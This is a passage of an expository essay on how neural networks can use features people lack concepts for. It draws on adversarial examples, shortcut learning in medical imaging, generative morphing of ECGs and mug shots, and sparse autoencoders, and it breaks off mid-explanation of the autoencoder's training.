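Boge illustrates both conditions with a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off the units they had matched with trees, the pictures contained fewer trees. Those units did for the network what the concept of a tree does for a person asked to draw one. But other units added stripes and greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn that a smudge belongs in a bedroom, so Boge concludes that the network had learned which patterns of pixels occur together and had no concept of a bed.

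In practice, a colleague with a new concept can explain it by relating it to older ones, but Boge expects that explanations from a network with only a proxy would sound like nonsense, even when the feature behind them is valuable.

Boge's evidence that networks can form proxies without help comes from features that people already knew. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions, and forced the information to pass through three units. After training, one unit tracked the pendulum's damping, another tracked its spring constant (which describes the force pulling it back), and the third was barely active. Nobody had given the network either quantity. But as Boge points out, the researchers could recognise what the units tracked only because they knew which quantities to plot them against.

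An experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests how physicists might notice a feature before they can identify it. They trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. Then they reweighted the collisions to spread the particle's reconstructed mass evenly, which removed the information the mass provided. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than guessing. In the other, it still did somewhat better than guessing until the team also removed the information from a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons fly off.

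Here the known quantities accounted for everything the network could do. If the network had still done better than chance after the team flattened every quantity on their list, it would have been using something else. If that remaining performance had also held up with another detector, a shortcut would have been less likely. People might still have a concept for the feature, though, because they can leave a familiar quantity off a list, as they did for years with the variance of the noise.

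Boge gives no confirmed case of the problem, and it is hard to see how he could, because confirming one would require somebody to form the missing concept, which would then no longer be missing. The nearest candidate is AlphaFold, whose second version predicted two thirds of the test structures in a 2020 competition to within experimental accuracy. Critics can reply that this success shows only that nobody has yet found the right description, perhaps one in familiar terms, and AlphaFold's track record can't settle whether they are right. In a later paper, *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge mentions methods that match a network's predictions with readable variables or formulas. He warns that researchers have demonstrated these methods on well-understood benchmark data, and that new, poorly understood data could be much harder.

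### Patterns that predict but that people cannot see

Experiments on photographs give firmer evidence that networks use features people can't recognise. In one example, a network labels a picture "panda". Researchers then change the pixels by an amount too small to see, and the network labels the picture "gibbon" with higher confidence. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. The network's mistake looks like a malfunction, and if it is one, we shouldn't expect to learn anything about pandas from it.

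Ilyas and colleagues disagreed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered each photograph in a labelled dataset slightly, until a trained network assigned it to another class chosen at random, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset was full of mistakes, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Because the new classes were random, what a person could see in a picture gave no clue to its label.

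Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On a standard set with ten classes, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, the network was right about 63% of the time. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. They call these patterns useful but non-robust features, because they predict the class in ordinary data but a tiny deliberate change can reverse them. Boge quotes their remark that the features are non-robust only "under a human-selected notion of similarity".

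In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that the patterns predict the labels but thinks it is still unsettled what they are. Some could be patterns in the data that only a non-human process can detect. Others could be artefacts, which arise from the way the network processes its input. He compares artefacts to lens flare in a photograph, which isn't an object in the scene but an effect of light interacting with the camera. Someone who understands cameras can use the flare to work out where the sun was. A predictive artefact might likewise inform people who know how it arises and mislead everyone else.

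A 1996 electronics experiment shows how this can go wrong. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University let software rearrange a circuit thousands of times until it could tell two audio tones apart. The final circuit worked almost perfectly, but it needed several components that had no physical connection to the rest. Thompson found that these components influenced the others through slight electromagnetic interference. The effect was real, but the circuit failed when he copied the design to another batch of components or even changed the room temperature.

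If imperceptible changes reverse a prediction that is otherwise accurate on fresh data, the network is relying on something people can't see. To find out whether it is an artefact, researchers would have to look for it with different equipment and a differently built model. Finding it in a second network of similar design is weaker evidence, because the two may process images in the same peculiar way. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues establishes that the patterns generalise to other photographs of the same kind. Buckner's question is compatible with that result, because he asks what produces the patterns.

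### A weak signal spread over the whole image

People can also miss a pattern because each part of the input contains very little of it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists don't know how to do. On X-rays, the networks reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals outside the training data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance. Body mass index and the pattern of diseases, the obvious explanations, predicted race poorly, with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61.

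The team then degraded the images to locate the signal. One filter blurred out fine detail and kept broad shapes, and another did the reverse. The networks still predicted race after strong filtering of either kind, in some cases when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Covering parts of the body did not show where the signal was either.

A simple calculation shows why such a signal is hard to find. Suppose an image is divided into 101 patches, and each patch on its own indicates the right one of two classes 60% of the time, independently of the others. A classifier that goes with the majority of the patches is right about 98% of the time, even though a single patch is nearly useless. If ten patches are covered, the majority of the remaining 91 is still right about 97% of the time, so under the deletion check those ten would seem hardly to matter.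 The same would be true of any other ten. Real patches are not independent, so the figures would differ, but the signal would be hard to find for the same reason.

If accuracy declines slowly whichever part of the image researchers remove, the feature is likely to be spread across the image. If the classifier were using a hospital's text tag, covering one corner would be enough to remove the signal. Heart tracings are similarly hard to test when the signal extends across several leads, which record the heart from different angles.

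A signal that fills the image could come from the exposure, the machine or the later processing rather than the patient's body, since these also affect every part of an X-ray. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that simulated changes to the contrast settings and field of view altered the networks' race predictions. The type of view also mattered, for instance whether staff had used a portable machine. If hospitals tend to image different groups of patients differently, a network can learn those differences. This probably accounts for part of the signal that Gichoya and colleagues found, but there may be other sources, and nobody has produced a full list of what the networks use.

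### A shortcut from the way the data were collected

The most common worry about an unknown feature is that it is an artifact of the dataset. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In their training data, the X-rays of COVID patients often came from one collection and those of other patients from another, so a network could classify nearly every X-ray correctly by recognising which collection it came from.

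DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way and tested them on images from other hospitals. The AUC dropped from above 0.99 on held-out images to between 0.7 and 0.8 on the new ones. Heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that show which side of the body is the left. The team could recognise these last two as shortcuts because they already knew that COVID-19 doesn't alter the markers on an X-ray.

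*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes a deliberately implausible prediction task. Networks were trained on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Since there is no plausible way for these habits to show in a knee, the networks were presumably using other things that vary with diet, such as the clinic, the X-ray machine and the patient's sex or race. If the label had been a plausible disease, the same scores might have been taken for a modest discovery.

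Shortcuts can survive the usual test on held-out data, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose a feature *A* completely determines whether an event happens, and half of all cases have the event. A second feature *B* agrees with *A* in 95% of cases but has no influence on the event. In the example from Nautilus below, *A* is a pair of drapes and *B* is a bed. A model that looks only at *B* and predicts the event whenever *B* is present is right exactly when *B* agrees with *A*:

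accuracy on held-out data = P(*B* agrees with *A*) = 95%

Now take the model to a site where *B* is unrelated to *A*, and let *p* be the share of cases there that have *B*. Among the cases with the event, the model is right in a share *p*. Among the cases without it, the model is right in a share 1 − *p*. Each group makes up half of the total:

accuracy at the new site = ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = 50%

The model has lost all its predictive power, and would have done so for any value of *p*. Testing on held-out data could not have revealed this in advance, because those data came from the same source as the training data and had the same association between *A* and *B*.

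*A* and *B* disagree in only 50 of 1,000 held-out cases, and only those 50 can distinguish a model that uses *A* from one that uses *B*. Researchers who know what *A* and *B* are can check the predictions on those 50. With a new phenomenon, nobody knows which cases those are, and a model that uses *B* and errs on 5% of cases looks like a good model. If *A* is also harder to read from the image than *B*, and a model using it errs on 6% of cases, training will favour *B*.

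Nautilus reports that researchers at Virginia Tech built a network that answers questions about a photograph by examining one small patch at a time. When asked whether a window had drapes, it answered about as accurately as the best humans. It started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, since the rooms with drapes in its training pictures were often bedrooms. It did not examine the window. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that machines pick up "facts about the dataset".

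A drop in accuracy at a new site is a warning sign of a shortcut, but it can have other causes. The variance of the laboratory sound was a real feature, yet a model that relied on it would also lose accuracy in a powder with finer grains. A shortcut can also pass the test. If the second hospital uses the same markers on its X-rays, *B* will agree with *A* there as well.

### A true regularity with a misleading cause

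A feature can predict the outcome correctly at many sites and still suggest the wrong action. In the 1990s, a team in Pittsburgh developed models to predict which pneumonia patients would have severe complications, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. According to Nautilus, neural networks were right more often than any other method. The team had also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was to send home patients who had asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

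The rule described the records correctly because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. Rich Caruana and colleagues later wrote about the case and concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, though nobody could see it by inspecting them.

Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would have complications on an ordinary ward, but only 5% do in intensive care, and the rate for other patients is 10%. The records will show a complication rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without. A model trained on these records will correctly predict a lower risk for patients with asthma as long as the hospital keeps sending them to intensive care. If doctors act on the prediction and send those patients home, the patients will lose the care that lowered their risk, and their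 complication rate will rise to 20% or more.

Testing at other hospitals may not reveal this, because many could have the same policy. Asthma does affect the course of pneumonia, so it is not a shortcut in the way that a marker on an X-ray is. The model has learned the combined effect of the disease and the treatment. To separate the two, researchers need records of who received which treatment, or ideally an experiment that changes the treatment. If the predicted risk for the same kind of patient is wrong after the treatment changes, the regularity depended on the treatment.

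This could easily happen with Vedaldi's network. If a harmless feature of the breast had led radiologists to call women back more often, and they had removed suspicious tissue before it became cancer, the network would associate the feature with low risk. A researcher who believed that the feature protected women from cancer would be wrong, even though the label, the prediction and the explanation were all correct.

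### When more than one feature fits

Each case so far has had one main answer, but the data often allow several. In the example with *A* and *B*, the 50 cases of disagreement can in principle show which feature a model uses. If *B* agreed with *A* in every case, no test on those data could separate them. This is non-uniqueness, where several different features or explanations work equally well and the data give no reason to choose one over another. Buckner connects unfamiliar features of this kind with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone can't determine which word will fit emeralds first examined after that date.

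Non-uniqueness also arises in cosmology, in a less artificial form. The gravity of matter between us and a distant galaxy bends the galaxy's light and slightly distorts its apparent shape, an effect called weak lensing. By measuring many galaxies, astronomers can map the matter, most of which is invisible. The maps have peaks, where matter is dense, and voids, where there is little of it. Researchers have trained networks on simulated maps without specifying which parts of a map to use. These networks, which again output numbers instead of classes, can estimate the total amount of matter in the universe and how strongly it clumps together more accurately than many standard statistics can.

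In *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2019) concluded that their network used the slopes around peaks. This made sense to cosmologists, who had long counted peaks for the same purpose because the densest ones often mark clusters of galaxies. The team then counted peaks by steepness instead of height, and on detailed maps without noise this simple method was more accurate than the network.

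*Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) applied attribution methods to a network for the same task and got a different answer. On maps without noise, regions with less matter than average received between 69% and 86% of the attribution. This answer was also plausible, since other theorists had argued that voids hold information about the universe's contents.

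Each team could point to earlier theory that supported its explanation, so agreement with theory could not show which explanation was right. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, described the general problem to Nautilus: "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

The two answers may not conflict. Gravity builds peaks by drawing matter out of the regions around them, so a universe with more pronounced peaks tends to have emptier voids. A network could estimate how strongly matter clumps from either, much as a model can predict the event from *A* or *B*. The steepness count shows that peaks hold enough information for an accurate estimate, but it doesn't show that the network ignored the voids. The attributions are evidence only about this network, and another equally accurate network might have used the peaks. The general limits on attribution methods also apply.

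When Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues added realistic noise to the maps, the attribution moved towards the densest regions, and between 36% and 68% of it fell on points more than three standard deviations above the average. This is probably because voids are shallow and noise hides them easily, while high peaks still stand out. So even for one task, whether a network relies on peaks or voids may depend on the quality of the maps. To find out which a particular network depends on, researchers would have to alter the peaks in a simulated map while leaving the voids unchanged, and then do the opposite. They can attempt this because cosmologists already have names for both features.

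## Generating examples to show what the classifier responds to

A correct attribution map can still give a scientist very little information, because it shows which part of the input affected the prediction but not which property of that part mattered. In *Sudden cardiac arrest prediction via deep learning electrocardiogram analysis*, Oberdier, Neri and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict cardiac arrest from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their heatmaps showed that the predictions depended mostly on the QRS complex, the sharp spike produced as the electrical signal spreads through the heart's main pumping chambers. But the spike has a height, a width, a direction and two slopes, and the heatmap would highlight the same stretch of the recording whichever of these raised the score.

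When a heatmap covers a flamingo's bill, the viewer can interpret it because she knows what a bill is. When it covers part of a heartbeat that looks normal to her, she still doesn't know what to look for there. It would help her more to compare two versions of the same heartbeat, one with a low score and one with a high score. An altered version of a real example that gets a different answer from the classifier is called a counterfactual. Generative morphing produces a series of them.

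### How to morph an example

Making a counterfactual by changing the input directly, in whichever direction raises the score, tends to produce adversarial examples, like the panda labelled "gibbon". Morphing mostly avoids this by using a generator, a second network that has learned to produce realistic examples.

A generator *G* turns a short list of numbers *z*, called a code, into an example. One common type, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses a real example into a code and a decoder (the *G* in what follows) that rebuilds the example from the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also keeps the codes close together, so a code between those of two real heartbeats should decode to a plausible heartbeat too.

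With *h* as the classifier's score, the procedure is:

1. Train *G* on real examples.
2. Pick one real case *x* and encode it as *z*₀, so that *G*(*z*₀) is close to *x*.
3. Work out how the score *h*(*G*(*z*)) responds to each number in the code, and move the code a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest.
4. Decode the new code and repeat, which gives a series of pictures.
5. Ask people to describe what changes in the series.
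6. Turn their description into a measurement, and check in real data whether it goes with the outcome.

Step 3 can be written as

*z*ₖ₊₁ = *z*ₖ + *η* ∇*h*(*G*(*z*ₖ))

where *η* is the step size and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the code. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of two things: how the score responds to each point of the input, and how each point of the input responds to the code. A plain Gradient heatmap shows only how the score responds to the input. Multiplying by the generator's own response removes any change that the generator cannot draw, which includes most of the invisible noise that would otherwise raise the score.

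The first four steps give evidence only about the model. If a classifier relied on a hospital's text tag, they would produce a clear series of generated examples in which the tag gradually appears. The sixth step tests whether the feature predicts the outcome in real cases, but even that would not rule out a tag.

### A network that predicts sudden cardiac death

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the fatal rhythms, but doctors have trouble working out who needs one. They rely mainly on the ejection fraction, an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the ultrasound.

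Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues looked for a better sign of sudden cardiac death in the ECG. They linked 441,614 ECGs from one Swedish region to death certificates and trained a 64-layer network of a standard design. Nature published their paper, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, in June 2026, together with the referees' reports and Obermeyer's replies.

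Sudden cardiac death is rare, so the network had few positive examples to learn from. In the first set of test data, only about 0.5% of ECGs came from patients who died this way within a year. Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, explains that the team got more out of the data by training the network on several tasks at once. One task was to predict sudden cardiac death among all patients, another was to predict it among only those who died within the year, and a third was to predict a low ejection fraction in patients who had had the ultrasound. The second task should help the network learn signs of a fatal rhythm, because general ill health is a poor guide to the cause of death among people who all died.

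The team divided the Swedish data into 30% for training, 30% for validation and a 40% "lockbox" that nobody opened. Researchers who keep checking a model against the same validation data can unintentionally fit the model to those data. Obermeyer therefore told Nature that, if the paper went ahead, the team would retrain the network in the same way on the 60% they had already used, freeze it, and recompute the main results on the lockbox. He added that he would understand if the editors changed their minds after seeing the new results.

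Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk for Sudden Cardiac* (2026) gives the final results. The lockbox analysis covered 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80.

| Result | Submitted version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| AUC for dangerous heart rhythms, US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC for arrests caused by such rhythms, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |
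| Share of Swedish ECGs classed as high risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Yearly rate of sudden cardiac death in that group | 6.1% | 7.0% |

The Swedish results improved on the lockbox, which suggests that the team had not overfitted to the validation data. However, the retrained network also had twice as much training data, which could have hidden a small drop caused by overfitting.

Patients with a low ejection fraction made up 1.9% of the sample and had a yearly rate of sudden cardiac death of 4.6%, below the 7.0% in the network's high-risk group. The ultrasound had not flagged 86.1% of the high-risk group, but this figure overstates how many it missed because it includes people who never had an ultrasound. In the submitted version, slightly more than half of the high-risk ECGs came from patients with no recorded ejection fraction. Among patients whose ejection fraction was measured and normal, those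 the network classed as high risk had a rate of 6.4%, still above the rate for patients with a low ejection fraction.

### Tests in other countries and on other deaths

ScienceAlert's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* reports that the American data came from almost 140,000 patients. The outcome in that data was a recorded ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, the fast rhythms that a defibrillator is designed to stop. Among patients with the riskiest 2.2% of ECGs, 29.1% had such a rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% overall. The Taiwanese data came from a hospital registry with 96 patients who later had a cardiac arrest and about 4,000 controls.

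One referee thought that these groups were too unlike the Swedish patients and suggested moving the results to the supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer kept them because no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, and death certificates, recorded rhythms and detailed case reviews are each prone to different errors. If the network had only learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates, there would be no reason for its predictions to match what heart monitors record in the US.

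During the same referee process, the team applied the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4%, to the American patients and found that it classed a surprisingly high 22.6% of the ECGs as high risk. Dangerous rhythms were in fact more common in this much larger group, at 10.9% a year, so the network was not simply giving inflated scores to foreign tracings. Obermeyer thinks that health in the US is poorer and more unequal, and that American hospitals record these rhythms more thoroughly because insurers pay more when they do.

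A network could also predict sudden cardiac death by detecting people who are very ill and likely to die of anything. As a negative control, the team checked whether the network also predicted arrests that had not started with a dangerous rhythm. If it had learned something specific to rhythm, it should predict these poorly. In the submitted version, its AUC for these arrests was 0.585 (95% interval 0.545 to 0.662), significantly lower than for arrests that had started with a dangerous rhythm. So the network had learned little about these other arrests, though perhaps something, since the whole interval is above 0.5.

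Another referee was less sure that the Swedish high-risk group was dying of treatable rhythms. Recorded rhythms made up a falling share of all events in the riskiest patients, which could mean that more of them were dying in ways a defibrillator could not prevent. Obermeyer replied that a patient who dies suddenly at home leaves no recording. He simulated a population in which doctors tested the riskiest tenth of patients about 10% less often, and the same decline appeared. Missing recordings could therefore explain the pattern, but the simulation does not show that they do. The team added both possibilities to the paper.

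High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator were 54.4% less likely to die of sudden cardiac death than expected. Doctors had chosen who received the devices, so only a randomised trial can show whether implanting them in people flagged by the network would save lives.

### The slur in lead aVL

None of these tests shows a cardiologist what to look for, so the team trained a variational autoencoder to produce single heartbeats and used the predictive network's score to guide it. They started with a real heartbeat from a low-risk patient and changed it over several thousand small steps into a high-risk version.

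Many of the changes in the morph were already known signs of risk. The overall direction of the electrical signal shifted to the left, which cardiologists call left axis deviation. The spike also grew less than it should from one chest lead to the next, a pattern doctors associate with poor blood supply to the heart. Nobody had given the network information about these signs, so it is reassuring that they appeared in the morph.

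One change was new. In aVL, one of the ECG's twelve leads, the normal heartbeat rises to a peak, drops sharply below the baseline (the S wave) and comes back up. In the high-risk version, the descent was slurred. It took longer and never went below the baseline, so there was no S wave.

To look for the slur in real patients, the team needed a number for it. They used the first and second differences of the QRS complex. If *v*ₜ is the voltage at moment *t*, these are

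first difference = *v*ₜ₊₁ − *v*ₜ

second difference = *v*ₜ₊₂ − 2*v*ₜ₊₁ + *v*ₜ

The first difference shows how fast the voltage is changing, and the second shows how abruptly that rate changes. A slurred descent makes both smaller in magnitude. Anyone can calculate them from an ordinary ECG without the network, which is useful because the team had not released the network's weights. Obermeyer told a disappointed referee that he would like to release them but was unsure how European privacy law would apply.

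The referee also pointed out that a missing S wave in aVL tends to occur together with left axis deviation, so the slur might just be another way of describing a known sign. The team's regressions had controlled for the axis from the start, along with heart rate and the lengths of the standard intervals, and the revised version showed the axis's coefficient beside the slur's. Lowering the first difference in aVL by one standard deviation was associated with a rise of about 0.10 percentage points in the one-year rate of sudden cardiac death. The corresponding figure for the axis was about 0.08 points. Both are modest compared with the average rate of about 0.5%, but the slur does add some predictive information beyond the axis. The second difference in aVL was not a significant predictor of sudden cardiac death in this analysis, although it did predict dangerous rhythms.

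Nobody has yet established what causes the slur. The team suspects that scar tissue breaks up the electrical signal as it passes through the muscle. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread scarring. But Scientific American reports that Obermeyer considers the link preliminary and that no biopsies have confirmed it.

### Would another run have found the same thing?

One referee was surprised that a single lead could matter so much, and asked how well the network would do with aVL alone. The referee also asked whether the team had repeated the experiment, because a generative model might reveal different features depending on the heartbeat it starts from.

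Obermeyer replied that they had run it several times and that aVL consistently showed the most striking changes. He didn't say how many times or give a measure of how similar the runs were. Instead, the team calculated the slur measurements in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on one lead. These analyses test which leads contain the information, not whether a newly trained generator would draw the same slur, but they changed the interpretation considerably.

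The single-lead networks had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.84 for all twelve leads combined. The network trained on aVL reached 0.79. Among the 1.8% of patients it ranked as riskiest, 3.0% died of sudden cardiac death within a year, the second-lowest figure of the twelve. The highest was just under 5%, though Obermeyer names different leads for it in his text and his table. The slur measurements worked about as well in most other leads as in aVL. After adjustment for the axis, the first difference was more strongly associated with sudden cardiac death in V5, a chest lead, than in aVL.

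Some of this overlap is built into the ECG. Machines calculate aVL as (I − III)/2, using the same electrodes as leads I and III, so a slur in aVL has to leave some trace in at least one of them. The chest leads have their own electrodes, so this arithmetic can't account for the signal there. Obermeyer concluded that the slur reflects a diffuse process in the heart muscle, and wrote that the result had challenged the team's prior belief. People can see the change most easily in lead aVL, but the network doesn't necessarily get most of its information from that lead.

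The slur also explains only a small part of the network's success. On its own, each of the two measurements in aVL had an AUC of 0.58. Among the 1.8% of patients each ranked as riskiest, the death rates were 1.4% and 1.6%, compared with 6.1% when the full network did the ranking. Obermeyer accepts this and says the measurements are meant to suggest physiological hypotheses. Calling the slur "what the network found" is therefore an overstatement, because the network also responds to other things, most of which are still unexplained.

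### Mug shots and judges

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, had already used morphing to study what influences judges when they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network on records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone.

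The pixels accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. If everything on record about a case accounted for 20% of the variation in who goes to jail, for example, the pixels would account for up to 10% of the total variation. That is still a large share for a photograph that is supposed to have no bearing on the decision. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, reports that the mug shot stayed highly predictive after the researchers controlled for race, skin colour and other demographics, as well as for facial features that previous research had emphasised.

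To find out what else the classifier responded to in the pictures, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce faces that another network can't tell from real ones. They then moved the generated faces along the gradient of the predicted decision, so that each face gradually became one that the classifier associated with jail or with release. They showed the results to people who had no part in the research and asked what differed. More than 30% of the participants gave answers like "well groomed", according to a summary by Bocconi University. The procedure also produced a second description, "heavy-faced". Both features correlated with the judges' real decisions beyond what known demographic and psychological factors could explain.

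Ludwig and Mullainathan say that neither ordinary people nor experts already knew of these influences, even tacitly. But the words that describe them are ordinary, and only the link between a familiar property of a face and a judge's decision was new. The study therefore doesn't show that morphing can convey something for which people have no concept.

Grooming may predict judges' decisions without influencing them. Someone who looks dishevelled in a mug shot may be homeless or ill, and the judge may learn this from the file or the hearing and take it into account. An experiment could test whether grooming itself affects decisions by giving judges the same case file with differently groomed photographs of the same person.

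### Changing one attribute at a time

In the heart and mug-shot studies, the gradient could change every number in the code at once. StylEx, a method developed at Google, searches for separate attributes instead. Its generator has many internal controls, each of which alters some aspect of the picture. Training penalizes the generator when the classifier scores a rebuilt image differently from the original, which pushes it to preserve whatever the classifier responds to. An automatic search then adjusts the controls one by one and keeps those that shift the score most.

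Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. For each attribute, they generated images with more and less of it and showed them to a panel of experts from several disciplines. The panel considered whether the attribute reflected the disease or was related to how people live or how clinics take pictures.

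Many attributes were well-known signs, such as an enlarged heart or particular types of cataract. Others looked like shortcuts. Underexposed chest X-rays raised the score for "abnormal", and eye makeup raised the score for low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The link with makeup probably arises because women wear it more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin levels. A doctor looking at a heatmap over the eyelids might have thought the classifier was responding to pale blood vessels there, but would be much less likely to make that mistake with a picture in which the eyeliner gets darker.

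The method also turned up differences between men's and women's retinas that the researchers had not found in the medical literature. These are hypotheses that someone still has to test by measuring the differences in other groups of patients.

### What a morph can leave out

A morph can only show features that its generator can produce. In the heart study, the generator produced one heartbeat at a time, while the predictive network received a ten-second recording. If the network also used irregularities in the timing between beats, no morph of a single beat could reveal them. Researchers can get some idea of what is missing by comparing the classifier's score for a real example with its score for the rebuilt one, *h*(*x*) − *h*(*G*(*z*₀)). If the score drops a lot when the generator rebuilds the example, the generator has lost something the classifier was using. A small difference is less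 informative, because the effects of two losses on the score can cancel out.

Generators can also add artifacts. Variational autoencoders tend to produce slightly blurred output, and a slurred descent is a kind of blur, so it was reasonable to suspect that the slur came from the generator and that the network happened to give blurred heartbeats a high score. The best evidence against this is that the first difference still predicts who dies when measured in real ECGs, which don't involve the generator.

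Several features usually change together in a morph, including some that the classifier ignores. Suppose that a classifier responds only to the slur *s* and not to the axis *a*, but one number *z* in the generator's code controls both, so that *s* = *z* and *a* = 2*z*. Raising *z* raises the score, so the morph increases *z*, and the axis moves twice as far as the slur. A person watching would probably name the axis as the feature the classifier uses. This can easily happen with features that go together in real patients, because the generator learned from those patients. StylEx reduces the problem by changing one control at a time, but a single control can still affect two features. The regressions in the heart study separated the slur from the axis in the patients' records. A doctor needs to know that, but it doesn't show how much the network relies on each.

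The choice of starting example also matters. Consider the earlier model, whose output is the larger of its two inputs, max(*x*₁, *x*₂). Starting from *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, a small change in *x*₂ has no effect on the output, so the morph raises only *x*₁. Starting from *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.6, it raises only *x*₂. Each series is correct for its starting point, but someone who saw only one would not learn that the model can also respond to the other input. Running the morph from many different patients partly solves this, provided the researchers report how often each change appears.

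The last step is to describe the change in words. In the mug-shot study, the researchers adopted the description "well groomed", although most participants did not use it. People tend to notice what they have words for, and they have many words for faces and heartbeats. Cardiologists had never described this slur, but they could already describe an ECG in terms of peaks, dips and slopes. Ten radiologists might describe an unfamiliar texture in breast tissue in ten different ways. Researchers can test a description by asking new people to rate real examples with it, then checking whether the ratings agree with one another and with the classifier's scores. People could not describe patterns like the ones Ilyas and colleagues hid in photographs, because they would see the same cat throughout the series.

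## Reading unnamed features from inside the network

A morph depends on a generator that can draw the feature and on people who can describe it. Another approach is to examine the activity inside the network directly. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, called an activation vector. If the network has learned to detect something, these vectors should contain traces of it, even if nobody has a word for it.

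### Concepts missing from the list

Early methods searched activation vectors for concepts that people had already named. Network dissection, for example, uses software to divide photographs into labelled regions such as "sky" or "airplane". It then gives each unit the label whose regions best match the places where the unit is most active. One network trained to recognise scenes turned out to have a unit for airplanes, which it had acquired while learning to identify hangars and airfields.

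In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Räz (2023) points out that this method can only find concepts that the software has labels for. He connects this to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. TCAV lets users add their own concepts, but nobody can collect example pictures of a tissue texture that no radiologist has noticed.

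Researchers can also drop the list and look at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. Räz argues that these pictures don't determine what the unit means. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything that falls under it, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts (a cat is an animal and usually has fur). A few example pictures are only a small part of an extension, and many different concepts fit them equally well.

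More examples can help. A picture of a polished drainpipe would distinguish "airplane" from "shiny tube". But somebody has to think of the shiny tube before looking for a drainpipe, and thinking of such alternatives is much harder with unfamiliar tissue.

Like Schuster and Boge, Räz puts more trust in a result when several independent methods agree on it. He also suggests testing the methods on synthetic data with labels for both the intermediate concepts and the final classes. Both checks would make the methods more trustworthy, but researchers still wouldn't know what to call a feature that all the methods agree on and nobody recognises.

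### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder removes the need for a list. It also addresses a problem with looking at single units, which often respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own combination of activity across many units. Any one unit then takes part in several features. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activation vectors alone:

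1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activation vector *x* from one layer each time.
2. An encoder multiplies *x* by a table of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result, and sets negative results to zero. This gives a new list *z*, typically many times longer than *x*, with one number for each feature in the dictionary.
3. A decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its number in *z*:

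   *x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

4. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constant *b* to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

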